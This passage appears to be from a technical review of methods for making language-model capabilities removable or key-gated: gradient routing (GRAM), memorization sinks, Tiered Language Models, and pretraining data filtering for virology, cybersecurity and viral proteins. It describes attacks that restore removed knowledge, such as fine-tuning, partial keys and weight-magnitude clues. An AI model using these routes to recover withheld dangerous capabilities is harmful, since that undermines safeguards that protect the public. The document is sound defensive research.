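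The core may still have learned some virology, since *p*_as lets private data update it directly. Even with *p*_as at zero, private data could affect the core indirectly. When a module is active on general text, its output changes the prediction error, and the core learns from that error. The core's training would be independent of the private data only if both probabilities were zero. Any remaining influence matters little if the developer wants to weaken the core's knowledge of a broad subject such as virology, but it matters a great deal if the core must never store a whistleblower's name.

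### Measuring a capability in training time

Roland and colleagues measure capabilities by the loss on text about each subject. A difference in loss is hard to interpret, because early improvements take far less training than later ones. They therefore convert each loss into a *compute ratio*:

compute ratio = *s*(ℓ) / *s*(ℓ₀).

Here ℓ is the loss of the model under test, and ℓ₀ is the final loss of an ordinary model trained on all the data. The function *s* gives the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach a given loss, estimated by fitting a smooth curve to its losses during training.

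Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology text after *s* steps is 10*s*^−0.15. The loss is 2.79 after 5,000 steps and 2.51 when training ends at 10,000. If a model with its virology module removed has a loss of 2.79, its compute ratio is 5,000/10,000 = 0.5. A model with a loss below 2.51 has a ratio above 1.

In this example, a ratio of 0.5 means that the correct token typically gets about 24% less probability than it would from the ordinary model, not that half the knowledge is gone. A ratio of zero isn't a realistic target, because general text teaches some of what a model needs to predict virology papers. The best standard is a filtered baseline's ratio.

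### Switching off a story topic

The simplest experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues made four topics private: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They trained one GRAM model with 26 million parameters and five filtered models for comparison. One filtered model was trained on none of the private topics, and each of the other four was trained on one.

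With only the alien module on, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.99 on alien stories, the same as the model trained on data filtered to keep those stories. On deadline stories, which neither model was supposed to be good at, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. GRAM scored slightly lower on general stories, at 0.93 against 0.97.

The difference also appeared in the model's stories. Given an opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when all the modules were off.

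The topic of bygone eras separated less well. Roland and colleagues report that GRAM scored 0.93 on it with the module on and 0.90 with it off. The filtered model, which had seen no private topics, also scored 0.90, so a model can learn most of what it needs for these stories from other stories. Removing a module therefore removes only what the core hasn't learned from other data.

Both probabilities involve trade-offs. As *p*_as rose from 0 to 1, the average ratio on switched-on topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04 because the core learned more from them, but the ratio on switched-off topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. Middle values of *p*_cr worked best. When *p*_cr was 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but only 0.87 with a module attached. When *p*_cr was 1, the core had come to depend on the modules and scored 0.79 without them.

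### Four dual-use subjects

Roland and colleagues then trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four private subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They also put general scientific papers in the core data so that a private module couldn't improve its score just by learning how papers are formatted.

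They compared GRAM with filtering and two other methods. *LoRA on a filtered base* trains a model without private data, freezes it, then trains one adapter for each private subject. MaxEnt starts with a model trained on everything and applies unlearning by entropy maximisation. The table averages the compute ratios over five configurations, one with no private subject and four with one each. "Retain" covers private subjects left on, and "forget" covers those removed. The last column gives the ratios for removed subjects after an attacker has fine-tuned the model on 512 sequences from each.

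| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

Most of the knowledge must still have been in the MaxEnt models' weights, even though MaxEnt appears to remove the most before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the attacker's data raised MaxEnt's ratio by 0.447. The same fine-tuning raised the filtered models' ratio by only 0.048, which shows how little that data could teach from scratch.

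GRAM's ratio rose by 0.087, which left it about 0.05 above filtering's. That gap is larger than the reported error margins, so a little private knowledge probably remained in GRAM's core. This is unsurprising, since *p*_as was 0.5 in this experiment.

GRAM and LoRA did better than filtering on the private subjects that were left on. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefited from learning several private subjects together, whereas each filtered model was trained on at most one. GRAM also sampled the private data three or four times as often as in the ordinary mixture, which may explain part of its advantage.

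The ratios behind these averages vary widely by subject. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. LoRA on a filtered base gave similar figures, so the high cybersecurity ratio is probably not a failure specific to GRAM. The core data included a lot of code and computer science, which must have helped both models predict cybersecurity papers. A model with its cybersecurity module switched off would still have much of the ability to predict such papers, and perhaps some useful skill in the subject.

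Roland and colleagues also multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised the number, performance on that module's subject rose smoothly to about the level of the ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed flat. Extraction also requires the removable module to supply what the core lacks, and this result is good evidence that it does, although the module still needs the core to work.

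### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, using more training data for larger models. In each case they kept virology and removed the other three private subjects. The table gives the average compute ratio on the removed subjects before and after the attacker's fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA on a filtered base |
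|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 → 1.051 | 0.704 → 1.089 | 0.652 → 1.024 |
| 800 million | 0.491 → 0.579 | 0.494 → 0.613 | 0.476 → 0.566 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 → 0.449 | 0.420 → 0.448 | 0.410 → 0.437 |

The three methods give similar results at every model size, which is the best evidence so far that GRAM's core resembles a filtered model. The ratios before fine-tuning fall as the models grow, likely because a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can get from any text. A larger model also learns details specific to a subject, which it can't do if it never trains on that subject.

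Part of the improvement after fine-tuning comes from the design of the test. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject. That was roughly a fifth of each subject's private data for the 50-million-parameter model, but about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. An attacker whose resources grew with the model would recover more. The two largest models were each trained only once.

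The larger models are still better at the forgotten subjects than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues note, so falling ratios don't mean that larger models are safer in absolute terms. A ratio of 0.42 at 5 billion parameters means that the model matches an ordinary model of that size 42% of the way through training. Training the ordinary model to that point takes thousands of times more compute than the smallest model's entire training run. If a certain level of skill in virology is dangerous, a large enough model might reach it even with the virology module deleted.

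With the virology module left on, GRAM's ratio on virology jumped from 1.02 at 2 billion parameters to 1.51 at 5 billion. This is poor evidence that modules work better in larger models, because Roland and colleagues attribute the jump to a change in how they combined small batches into large ones. The old procedure had weakened the modules' training, so they had compensated by sampling private data more often, and they kept the extra sampling after fixing the procedure. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, the new procedure alone raised the ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on forgotten subjects almost unchanged.

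### Private data without a label

Filtering works only on data that someone has identified as private. If a virology paper carries no label, it goes into the general data and the whole model learns from it. Gradient routing can do better, because an unlabelled paper may still mostly update the private module. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. Training on labelled data first creates useful features in the private module. Those features help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct.

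The two-weight model from earlier shows the effect. Suppose *w*₁ belongs to the core, *w*₂ belongs to the private module, and labelled data have already brought *w*₂ to 0.9 while *w*₁ is still 0. Unlabelled examples now train both weights, which move by equal amounts until they sum to 1, so *w*₁ finishes at 0.05 and *w*₂ at 0.95. Deleting the module then removes 95% of the ability. With filtering, the unlabelled examples would train the core alone, and *w*₁ would reach 1.

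The same effect probably explains why GRAM's core learns so little from the private batches that update it. The private module also runs on those batches and has already reduced much of the error.

Absorption requires the private module to run on unlabelled text. In DEMix, an unlabelled private document goes only to the general expert, which then learns the private subject. Cloud and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove their ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, but it also harmed performance on other stories more. Deleting the DEMix expert for forest stories made the model better at them, because the general expert had learned from far more text than the deleted expert had.

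Shilov and colleagues measured how much private knowledge leaks into the general weights. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as private, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the private weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Even without masks, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the private weights than English text, as expected from absorption.

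Roland and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models after removing the labels from half of all the training data. With GRAM, they ran and updated the core and every auxiliary module on unlabelled batches. With filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled data as general.

| Method | Core | Forget | Forget after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| Filtering | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
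| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.986 | 0.854 | 0.857 |

The attack, a little fine-tuning, reduced GRAM's lead over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09, though GRAM still removed more than the other methods. The core had probably learned some of the private subjects in a form that was easy to restore.

The test also removed labels at random, so every kind of private text still had plenty of labelled examples. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes. One might recognise research papers on viruses but miss forum posts about growing them at home, and then no module would have learned from posts of that kind. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions they want to study.

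The Wikipedia experiment was somewhat more realistic, because an automatic classifier labelled whole articles and plenty of biology remained in articles on other subjects. Selective gradient masking still removed slightly more biology than the strict filter did, and it preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. On those subjects, the model performed like an ordinary one trained with 62% of the compute, compared with 33% for the strict filter. The figure was 93% for a filter that removed only biology articles, so selective gradient masking did lose some neighbouring knowledge along with the biology.

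### Why the LoRA result matters

In LoRA on a filtered base, the developer trains an ordinary model on general data, then adds the private capabilities with LoRA. With accurate labels, this method matched GRAM and was slightly harder to attack, even though it uses no gradient routing.

To test whether the kind of module mattered, Roland and colleagues tried GRAM at 100 million parameters with LoRA adapters instead of its auxiliary MLPs. At the same scale, they also fine-tuned a filtered base model with small MLPs instead of LoRA adapters. The results depended on the training procedure and hardly at all on the kind of module.

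GRAM and LoRA on a filtered base both limit what the shared weights learn from private data, and LoRA's base never sees those data at all. The previous section's private experts were also added to a frozen model, but that model had already learned to use software tools, so closing the gate left much of the ability in place. With a filtered base, a similar addition can come close to extraction. A developer may therefore be able to add the gate after pretraining if the private data were kept out of pretraining.

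Using LoRA is also safer for highly sensitive facts, because private data cannot have influenced the base model if the labels are right. GRAM with *p*_as at 0.5 does not guarantee this.

GRAM did better than LoRA adapters when labels were missing and when several private modules were on at once. With all four modules on, GRAM's ratio was 0.90 on general text and 0.95 on virology, compared with 0.76 and 0.78 for all four LoRA adapters added together. GRAM had never trained with all its modules on, and Roland and colleagues don't yet know why its modules combine better.

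The main experiment may also have favoured LoRA, because private data made up only 1% of the total and adapters can learn only a limited amount. In the children's stories, where four of the 48 topics were private, LoRA scored 0.84 on general stories against GRAM's 0.94. LoRA removed private topics more thoroughly, with a ratio of 0.69 against GRAM's 0.77, but part of that difference may reflect a weaker model.

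### What has to be settled before training

All of these methods require the developer to choose the private subjects and label at least some of the data before training begins. If the developer learns only after training that another subject is dangerous, that subject has no module of its own, and the model's knowledge of it is probably spread through the core. The developer would then have to retrain the model or fall back on unlearning.

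Neither GRAM nor selective gradient masking has been shown to remove a model's ability to perform dangerous tasks. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, which usually tracks other abilities but can miss some. For example, a model might predict virology papers poorly because it lacks their vocabulary, but still reason well about an experiment a user describes in plain words.

Roland and colleagues also expect GRAM to be hard to build into a production system, and Anthropic has not used it in one. After pretraining, a commercial model is trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. If the private modules are on during that stage, the core may learn private material from the examples. If they are off, the core may change so much that the modules no longer work well with it. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to do this stage with GRAM, and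 they don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation.

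## Can one set of weights hold many private parts, or a part that needs a key?

Small experiments suggest that one set of weights can hold many separately removable parts, or a part that needs a key, if the developer trains the network for it from the start. One model with a billion parameters was trained so that what it learned from each of about six million Wikipedia articles could be removed separately. Even smaller models held a private capability that appeared only when someone rearranged about 5% of the weights according to a secret key. Removing an article's contribution from the first model has much the same effect as retraining without that article. The keyed capability remains in the published files, so it stays private only if nobody works out the key.

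### A mask for every source

GRAM gives each private subject its own module, which is practical for four subjects but not for six million articles. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (NULLs), Ghosal and colleagues let the private parts overlap. They divide the neurons of each MLP into a *shared backbone*, which runs on every text, and a pool of *sinks*. Each source, such as one article, uses its own small selection of sinks. The MLP's output is

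*y* = *W*(*m*ₛ ⊙ *a*),

where *a* is the list of neuron activations, *W* holds the output weights and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask *m*ₛ is 1 for the backbone and for the sinks of source *s*, and 0 for all other sinks.

In the Wikipedia model, each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. The software chose them by feeding the article's title into a pseudo-random number generator, which always gives the same result for the same title. Nobody has to store the masks, and articles on related subjects don't get similar ones. There are more than 10²⁰⁰ ways to pick 100 sinks from 8,000, so masks are practically unlimited. About 75,000 articles use each sink, and two articles have 1.25 sinks in common on average.

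The software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, compares it with a similar list for each source, and switches on the sinks for the source whose list is closest. An operator removes a source by excluding it from this comparison, which takes no training and changes no weights. A prompt can still affect which of the remaining sources the software picks.

### How facts settle in the sinks

No one labels which facts belong to a single article. These facts separate from the rest because articles interfere with each other less in the sinks than in the backbone. A very small model shows how well this works.

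Suppose there are 99 articles, and the model's output on article *i* is

*y* = *b* + *s*ᵢ,

where *b* is shared and *s*ᵢ is the article's own sink. The target is 1 if the article contains a certain fact and 0 if it doesn't. Everything starts at zero. Each training step on article *i* changes *b* and *s*ᵢ by the same amount, so *b* always equals the sum of all the sinks. Once the model fits every article, the sink is 1 − *b* for an article with the fact and −*b* for an article without it. If *k* articles contain the fact, then

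*b* = *k*(1 − *b*) − (99 − *k*)*b* = *k* − 99*b*,

which gives *b* = *k*/100.

| Articles containing the fact | Shared part | Sink of an article containing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A fact that appears in only one article ends up almost entirely in that article's sink. If it appears in all 99 articles, it ends up in the shared part, because every article updates the shared part while only one updates each sink.

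Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, the work that introduced the idea, proved a related result for a simplified network in which only the output weights learn. Suppose training takes *N* steps, *k* of them on one repeated text. The backbone's score for the memorised next token is then at most

γ*k*(1 − *c*) − γ(*N* − *k*)ε*c*.

γ is the step size, *c* is a lower limit on the probability the model gives to any token, and ε is the smallest similarity between the backbone's activations on the repeated text and on any other text. The first term is what the repeated text adds, and the second is what the other texts erase. The bound for the sinks is similar, except that the erasing term is multiplied by the fraction of other texts that use the sinks, which is 1/80 in the Wikipedia model. Unlike the proof for the backbone, the proof for the sinks has a gap, because it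 uses the smallest similarity between texts where it needs the largest.

They also tracked memorisation in a model that saw one children's story every 40 steps. An ordinary model kept learning the story and then forgetting much of it before the next appearance. With sinks, the model's memory of the story varied less and was better. In a run with 100 repeated stories, the backbone itself at first memorised some of the text but lost part of it later in training.

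Ghosal and colleagues first tried gradient masking, letting repeated stories update only a reserved set of neurons. The model learned more slowly, and deleting the reserved neurons made it worse at stories it had never seen. This happens because the two parts learn to rely on each other. If the reserved neurons contribute 0.3 to an output that should be 1, the general neurons learn to supply 0.7, and they still supply 0.7 once the reserved ones are gone. Any particular sink is usually off during training, so the backbone can't learn to depend on it like this.

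The 2025 version removed only part of what the model had memorised. With the sinks deleted, the loss on repeated stories rose to about 66% of the level in a model that hadn't memorised them. That version switched on 30% of the pool for each text, and the separation failed at 70%. The Wikipedia model used 1.25%, so the smaller overlap probably contributed to its better results.

The labels also have to be consistent. Giving a repeated story the wrong identifier 10% of the time had little effect on isolation, but at 50% the method isolated much less. This could matter for material from the open web. If fifty websites copy a newspaper article and the developer treats each copy as a separate source, the model will learn its contents as shared knowledge, and removing the newspaper's own page will achieve little.

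### Six million Wikipedia articles

Ghosal and colleagues trained the Wikipedia model on about 32 billion tokens, or seven passes through the whole encyclopedia. They blocked attention between articles in the same batch of text because that attention could have carried information from one article into another's sinks.

To test what the model knew, they had GPT-5 turn sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with several plausible wrong answers. They scored each question by its *truth ratio*:

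TR = *P*(*a* | *q*)^(1/|*a*|) / average of *P*(*a*′ | *q*)^(1/|*a*′|),

where *q* is the question, *a* is a paraphrase of the right answer, *a*′ runs over the wrong answers and |*a*| is the number of tokens in *a*. The exponent stops long answers from losing merely because they are long. For example, a two-token answer with probability 0.04 scores 0.2. If the wrong answers average 0.05, the truth ratio is 4. A ratio above 1 counted as knowing the fact.

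They then removed articles and compared the result with a model retrained without them, using three kinds of fact:

- *Shared facts* appear in more than one article.
- *Unique facts* appear in one article, and the retrained model gets them wrong.
- *Inferred facts* also appear in only one article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway, presumably by working them out from other articles.

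Removing an article sharply lowered the truth ratio on its unique facts and left the ratio on inferred and shared facts almost unchanged. On all three kinds, the average ratio was close to the retrained model's. The researchers defined unique facts as ones the retrained model does badly on, so the more informative result is that the NULL also failed on those facts but kept the inferred ones. The standard unlearning methods they tried on Wikipedia articles couldn't separate the two kinds.

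It is less clear where the shared facts were stored. When the operator removes an article, the software switches on the sinks of the next-closest article, which may contain the same fact. Ghosal and colleagues report no test with every sink off, so some of the surviving knowledge may have come from the neighbour's sinks instead of the backbone. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to remove the article, but it leaves part of the explanation unconfirmed.

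Experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia tested the size of the sinks. Raising the number per article from 50 to 250, with the overlap between articles held constant, raised the average truth ratio on article-specific facts from about 1 to 5.8. The increase in size had no consistent effect on how much remained after removal. Increasing the overlap made the model remember less and let slightly more leak into the backbone.

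The design did not measurably reduce general ability. On four standard tests, the model averaged 56.0%, against 55.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. But both models were weak. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning where guessing scores 50%, they scored 53% and 51%. Tests like these could hardly reveal damage to more advanced abilities.

### Removing the Harry Potter books

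An article is a tiny source, so Ghosal and colleagues also tried removing a larger one, the seven Harry Potter books. They trained another billion-parameter model on the books and 3.8 billion tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. They sorted the web pages into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated the books as one more cluster. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web pages alone.

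With the books' sinks off, the model did no better than the comparison model at predicting the books' text or answering 200 questions about them. Given the opening words of the first book, the model mentioned Hogwarts, Dudley and Madame Maxime when the sinks were on, but wrote about a city council meeting when they were off.

They then attacked the model in two ways. In the first, an algorithm searched for the shortest prompt that would make the model reproduce a passage from the books. If a ten-token prompt can make the model produce a fifty-token passage, the model must have memorised much of that passage. By this measure, the model with its sinks off had memorised no more than the comparison model.

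In the second attack, a relearning test, they fine-tuned each model on part of the books and measured its loss on another part. The NULL improved at nearly the same rate as the model that had never seen the books, whereas fewer than ten fine-tuning steps undid NPO in an ordinary model. Because the test used separate passages and a filtered baseline, this is strong evidence that the backbone kept little from the books, at least at this scale.

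The web pages probably included reviews and fan sites, which both models could learn from. The experiment tested whether the books' influence was gone, not whether the model had lost its knowledge of the subject.

### Switching sinks off and deleting them

In all of these tests, the software removed a source by using other sinks, without changing the weights. That is enough for a hosted model, but someone who downloads the model can regenerate the mask from the article's title and switch the sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can remove a source permanently by setting its sinks' weights to zero, but they didn't measure how this affects the rest of the model.

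A few deletions should do little harm, since each removes only one sink in 80. But the share of the pool left after *n* deletions is about (79/80)ⁿ, which falls to half after 55. A developer who received thousands of removal requests couldn't meet them all this way and still have a useful model to publish.

Even switching off an article's part excludes the article only approximately. The replacement article shares an average of 1.25 sinks per layer with the removed one, so a little of the removed part often still runs. The backbone and attention layers were also trained on the removed article. The wiring therefore doesn't guarantee that the article's influence is gone, and the evidence that NULLs remove it has to come from the comparison with retraining.

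As with GRAM, the developer must choose the removable parts before training. A developer who groups pages by publisher can remove a publisher, but no mask matches a request from one person mentioned on many publishers' pages. Ghosal and colleagues leave such requests as an open problem. They also don't know how to train a NULL to follow instructions without disturbing the separation.

### A key that rearranges the weights

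A developer may want to publish one model for everybody but let only authorised users reach its private capability. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes *Tiered Language Models* for this. Anyone can download and run the weights as they are. Authorised users also receive a secret key, a list of parameters to swap. Swapping them turns the weights into a second model with extra abilities.

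Rearranging a model's weights can change what it computes. Suppose one layer adds 1 and the next doubles the result. An input of 3 becomes 8, but if we swap the two operations, it becomes 7. The key in a Tiered Language Model specifies many small swaps, each of which exchanges a neuron or a whole attention head with its counterpart in a different layer. Swaps within one MLP would be useless, because reordering its neurons doesn't change its output. The key for the model with 180 million parameters contains 878 neuron swaps and two attention-head swaps, which together move about 5% of the parameters.

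Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns ordinary public text in both arrangements. Training updates the movable parameters using only errors made with the key applied, and updates the other 95% using errors from both arrangements. Because errors in the public arrangement don't change the movable parameters, the model learns to depend on them less in that arrangement.

In the second stage, the developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable parameters on private data with the key applied. They minimise

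*L*_private + β × KL(public model before ‖ public model now),

where *L*_private is the prediction error on private data. The second term uses the same measure of difference as distillation, and here it penalises any change in how the public arrangement predicts public text. In the main experiments β was 0.1.

The public model still uses the private parameters, but in different places. The noninterference proof therefore doesn't apply, and only experiments can show whether private knowledge affects the public model's answers.

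### Why the key has to be there during training

In an appendix, El Feghali and colleagues test whether a developer could skip the first stage and apply a key to a finished model. They made random swaps in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. When the swaps covered 5% of the parameters, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model kept some of its ability, but the swaps brought no benefit to offset the loss.

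They also applied a key to an ordinary model with 180 million parameters and then fine-tuned it on two billion tokens of Spanish. Its loss on English text started above 5 nats, compared with about 3.1 for a tiered model of that size with its key applied. The loss fell during fine-tuning but never reached the tiered model's level.

These tests show that random swaps between layers don't turn a finished model into two good models. For a gate to make the same weights work in two arrangements, the model has to be trained in both. The tests don't show that this training has to start from random weights, because nobody continued training a finished model in both arrangements.

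They also don't show that every gate needs joint training. Huang and Singh's mask worked reliably on private experts they had added to a finished model. Choi's secret rotation can also be applied after training, though it doesn't hide any capability. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* uses a key to control access to adapters, which reduced leakage but didn't stop it entirely. In its tests, attackers with a wrong key or no key picked the right person's name out of 50 or 100 candidates about 2% to 12% of the time, compared with 1% or 2% for guessing.

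### What the key unlocked

El Feghali and colleagues tried three private capabilities, chosen as harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

The keyed arrangement of a 650-million-parameter model improved steadily at Spanish as it trained on four billion tokens of the language, and its English stayed level. The public arrangement didn't improve at Spanish. Given the prompt "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"), it repeated fragments of the prompt. The keyed arrangement continued in good Spanish, but unhelpfully described the capital as one of the cities in the province of Madrid.

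Next, they taught a model of the same size to follow instructions. Another language model judged the answers. The keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 steps, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%. The two rates add up to roughly 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the arrangements with each other. If so, the public arrangement's answers did not necessarily get worse.

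The third test used 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. A model with 180 million parameters trained on their biographies about 25 times. It recalled every tested fact with the key and none without it.

The method can also put several private parts in one model, arranged in levels. A 180-million-parameter model learned German, Turkish and Spanish behind three keys, each moving a different 5% of the parameters. Its loss on public text changed by less than 0.005 nats throughout. Each level includes the ones below it, so a user cleared for Spanish also gets German and Turkish, and granting Spanish alone would require a different design.

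Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the compute. El Feghali and colleagues found that training the keyed arrangement on only one step in 20 adds about 5% and still lets it learn Spanish almost as well afterwards. They tested this at 180 million parameters, but trained their main models on both arrangements at every step. The public arrangement also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

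### Getting in without the key

El Feghali and colleagues let an attacker fine-tune the public arrangement on half of the invented biographies. The attacker's model soon memorised that half but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes. Two models with no earlier training on the biographies gave the same result. The test is fair because nobody can infer one invented person's salary from another's, and it shows that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't bring the hidden facts back.

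An attacker with most of the key did no better. El Feghali and colleagues applied random portions of it, 100 times for each size, and recall stayed near zero until the portion exceeded 90%. They compare the key to a cryptographic secret in this respect but say they have no cryptographic proof. Recall of exact facts is also a coarse measure. If each correct swap slightly improved the rearranged model's ordinary English, an attacker could look for correct swaps a few at a time, even before the model recalled any facts. El Feghali and colleagues list a structured search for the key among the attacks they haven't tried.

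The published weights contain clues about which neurons the key moves. After private training, these neurons tend to have smaller weights than the others. If an attacker knew how many neurons the key moves and picked that many with the smallest weights, about 54% of the picks would be correct, compared with about 5% of random picks. The attacker would still have to find out which neuron swaps with which, but the search would be much smaller. A cleverer attack might find other clues.

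The evidence comes only from small models. The group's published models range from 20 to 650 million parameters, according to McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, the page for one of them. The page includes that model's key, so other researchers can test both arrangements and try to find attacks.

For now, a developer can more simply put the private capability in a LoRA adapter and withhold it. An adapter with 1% of the model's parameters learned Spanish about as well as the keyed arrangement. El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding parameters works against open release and that adapters are awkward to serve to many users. Their key is also far smaller, at an estimated 266 kibibytes for a model with 100 billion parameters, compared with 1.9 gibibytes for the adapter. But a vetted laboratory can easily download two gibibytes, and if the base model never saw the private data, the public files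 contain nothing for an attacker to unlock. A Tiered Language Model's files contain the private capability from the day of release. If the key leaks or someone works it out years later, everyone who has kept a copy can use that capability, and the developer cannot change the key for those copies.

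## What can a model still do when the private part was never learned?

A model that never saw the private data can still have much of the private capability. It may infer some of it from related knowledge, find it in a prompt, or learn it from a modest amount of new data. This limits what gated training can achieve, because a core that resembles a filtered baseline will have the baseline's abilities too.

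### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with text on dual-use biology and some without. To find that text, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents that the makers of WMDP had collected for unlearning. Their strong filter removed every training document with at least two of these terms, which was 8–9% of all documents. A weaker version had a small classifier double-check the documents from the last stage of training, and removed only about 5% of the documents from that stage. The classifier used less than 1% of the training compute.

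Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance in that format. On multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general knowledge.

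The advantage of filtering appeared when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text. A few hundred steps had usually been enough to undo earlier safeguards. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as we would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

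Anthropic published a similar study the same month, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. Always picking the longest answer scores higher than both figures on the biology questions, so it's hard to know how much either figure reflects knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning or prompting would restore what the filter had removed, leaving that to future work.

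### Larger models lose more and still improve

Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) filtered medical content out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed single tokens instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the rest of a page that mentions a disease once. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

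The 1/7,000 figure is rough. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more data, so compute grew with the square of model size. By that scaling, the matching ordinary model would have about 20 million parameters. The smallest model in the study had 61 million, so the figure seems to be an extrapolation. It also isn't comparable with GRAM's compute ratios, which come from a single training run.

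Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, as in Roland and colleagues' comparison with GRAM, but larger filtered models still did better than smaller ones. Suppose the loss on medical text is proportional to *C*^−0.10 for ordinary models and *C*^−0.06 for filtered ones, where *C* is compute, measured so that the two losses are equal at *C* = 1. A filtered model with compute *C* then matches an ordinary model with compute *C*^0.6, so it needs *C*^0.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. That factor is about 6 when *C* is 100 and about 40 when *C* is 10,000, but the filtered model's loss still falls by 24% over that range.

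Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a capable enough model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

A filtered model can also recognise the subject it never learned. A linear probe could pick out medical tokens from the filtered models' activations almost as well as from the ordinary model's. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse health questions, the model with medical tokens removed refused about twice as often as the ordinary one. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusals.

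### Viral proteins

A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in a protein, much as a language model learns to predict words. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and people could misuse them to help design pathogens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, tests data filtering by training models of a standard design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of about 50 million sequences.

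Models trained without viral proteins predicted non-viral proteins as well as ordinary models did. They were worse at viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well each model's ranking of mutations correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for ordinary models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones, so training on non-viral proteins alone produced about 36% of the improvement.

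The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the damage to sequence prediction. For the family that includes influenza, filtering lowered the correlation on mutations by only 0.018. Filtering tended to do the most damage where the ordinary model was strongest, so the ordinary model may have had little influenza knowledge to remove.

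Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences. The largest model caught up with the ordinary one at predicting viral sequences after 12 to 20 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost 47 to 79 US dollars. By a rough count, that is less than half a percent of the compute used in its original training. Smaller models needed less compute to catch up. The largest model's ability to rank mutations recovered even sooner than its ability to predict sequences.

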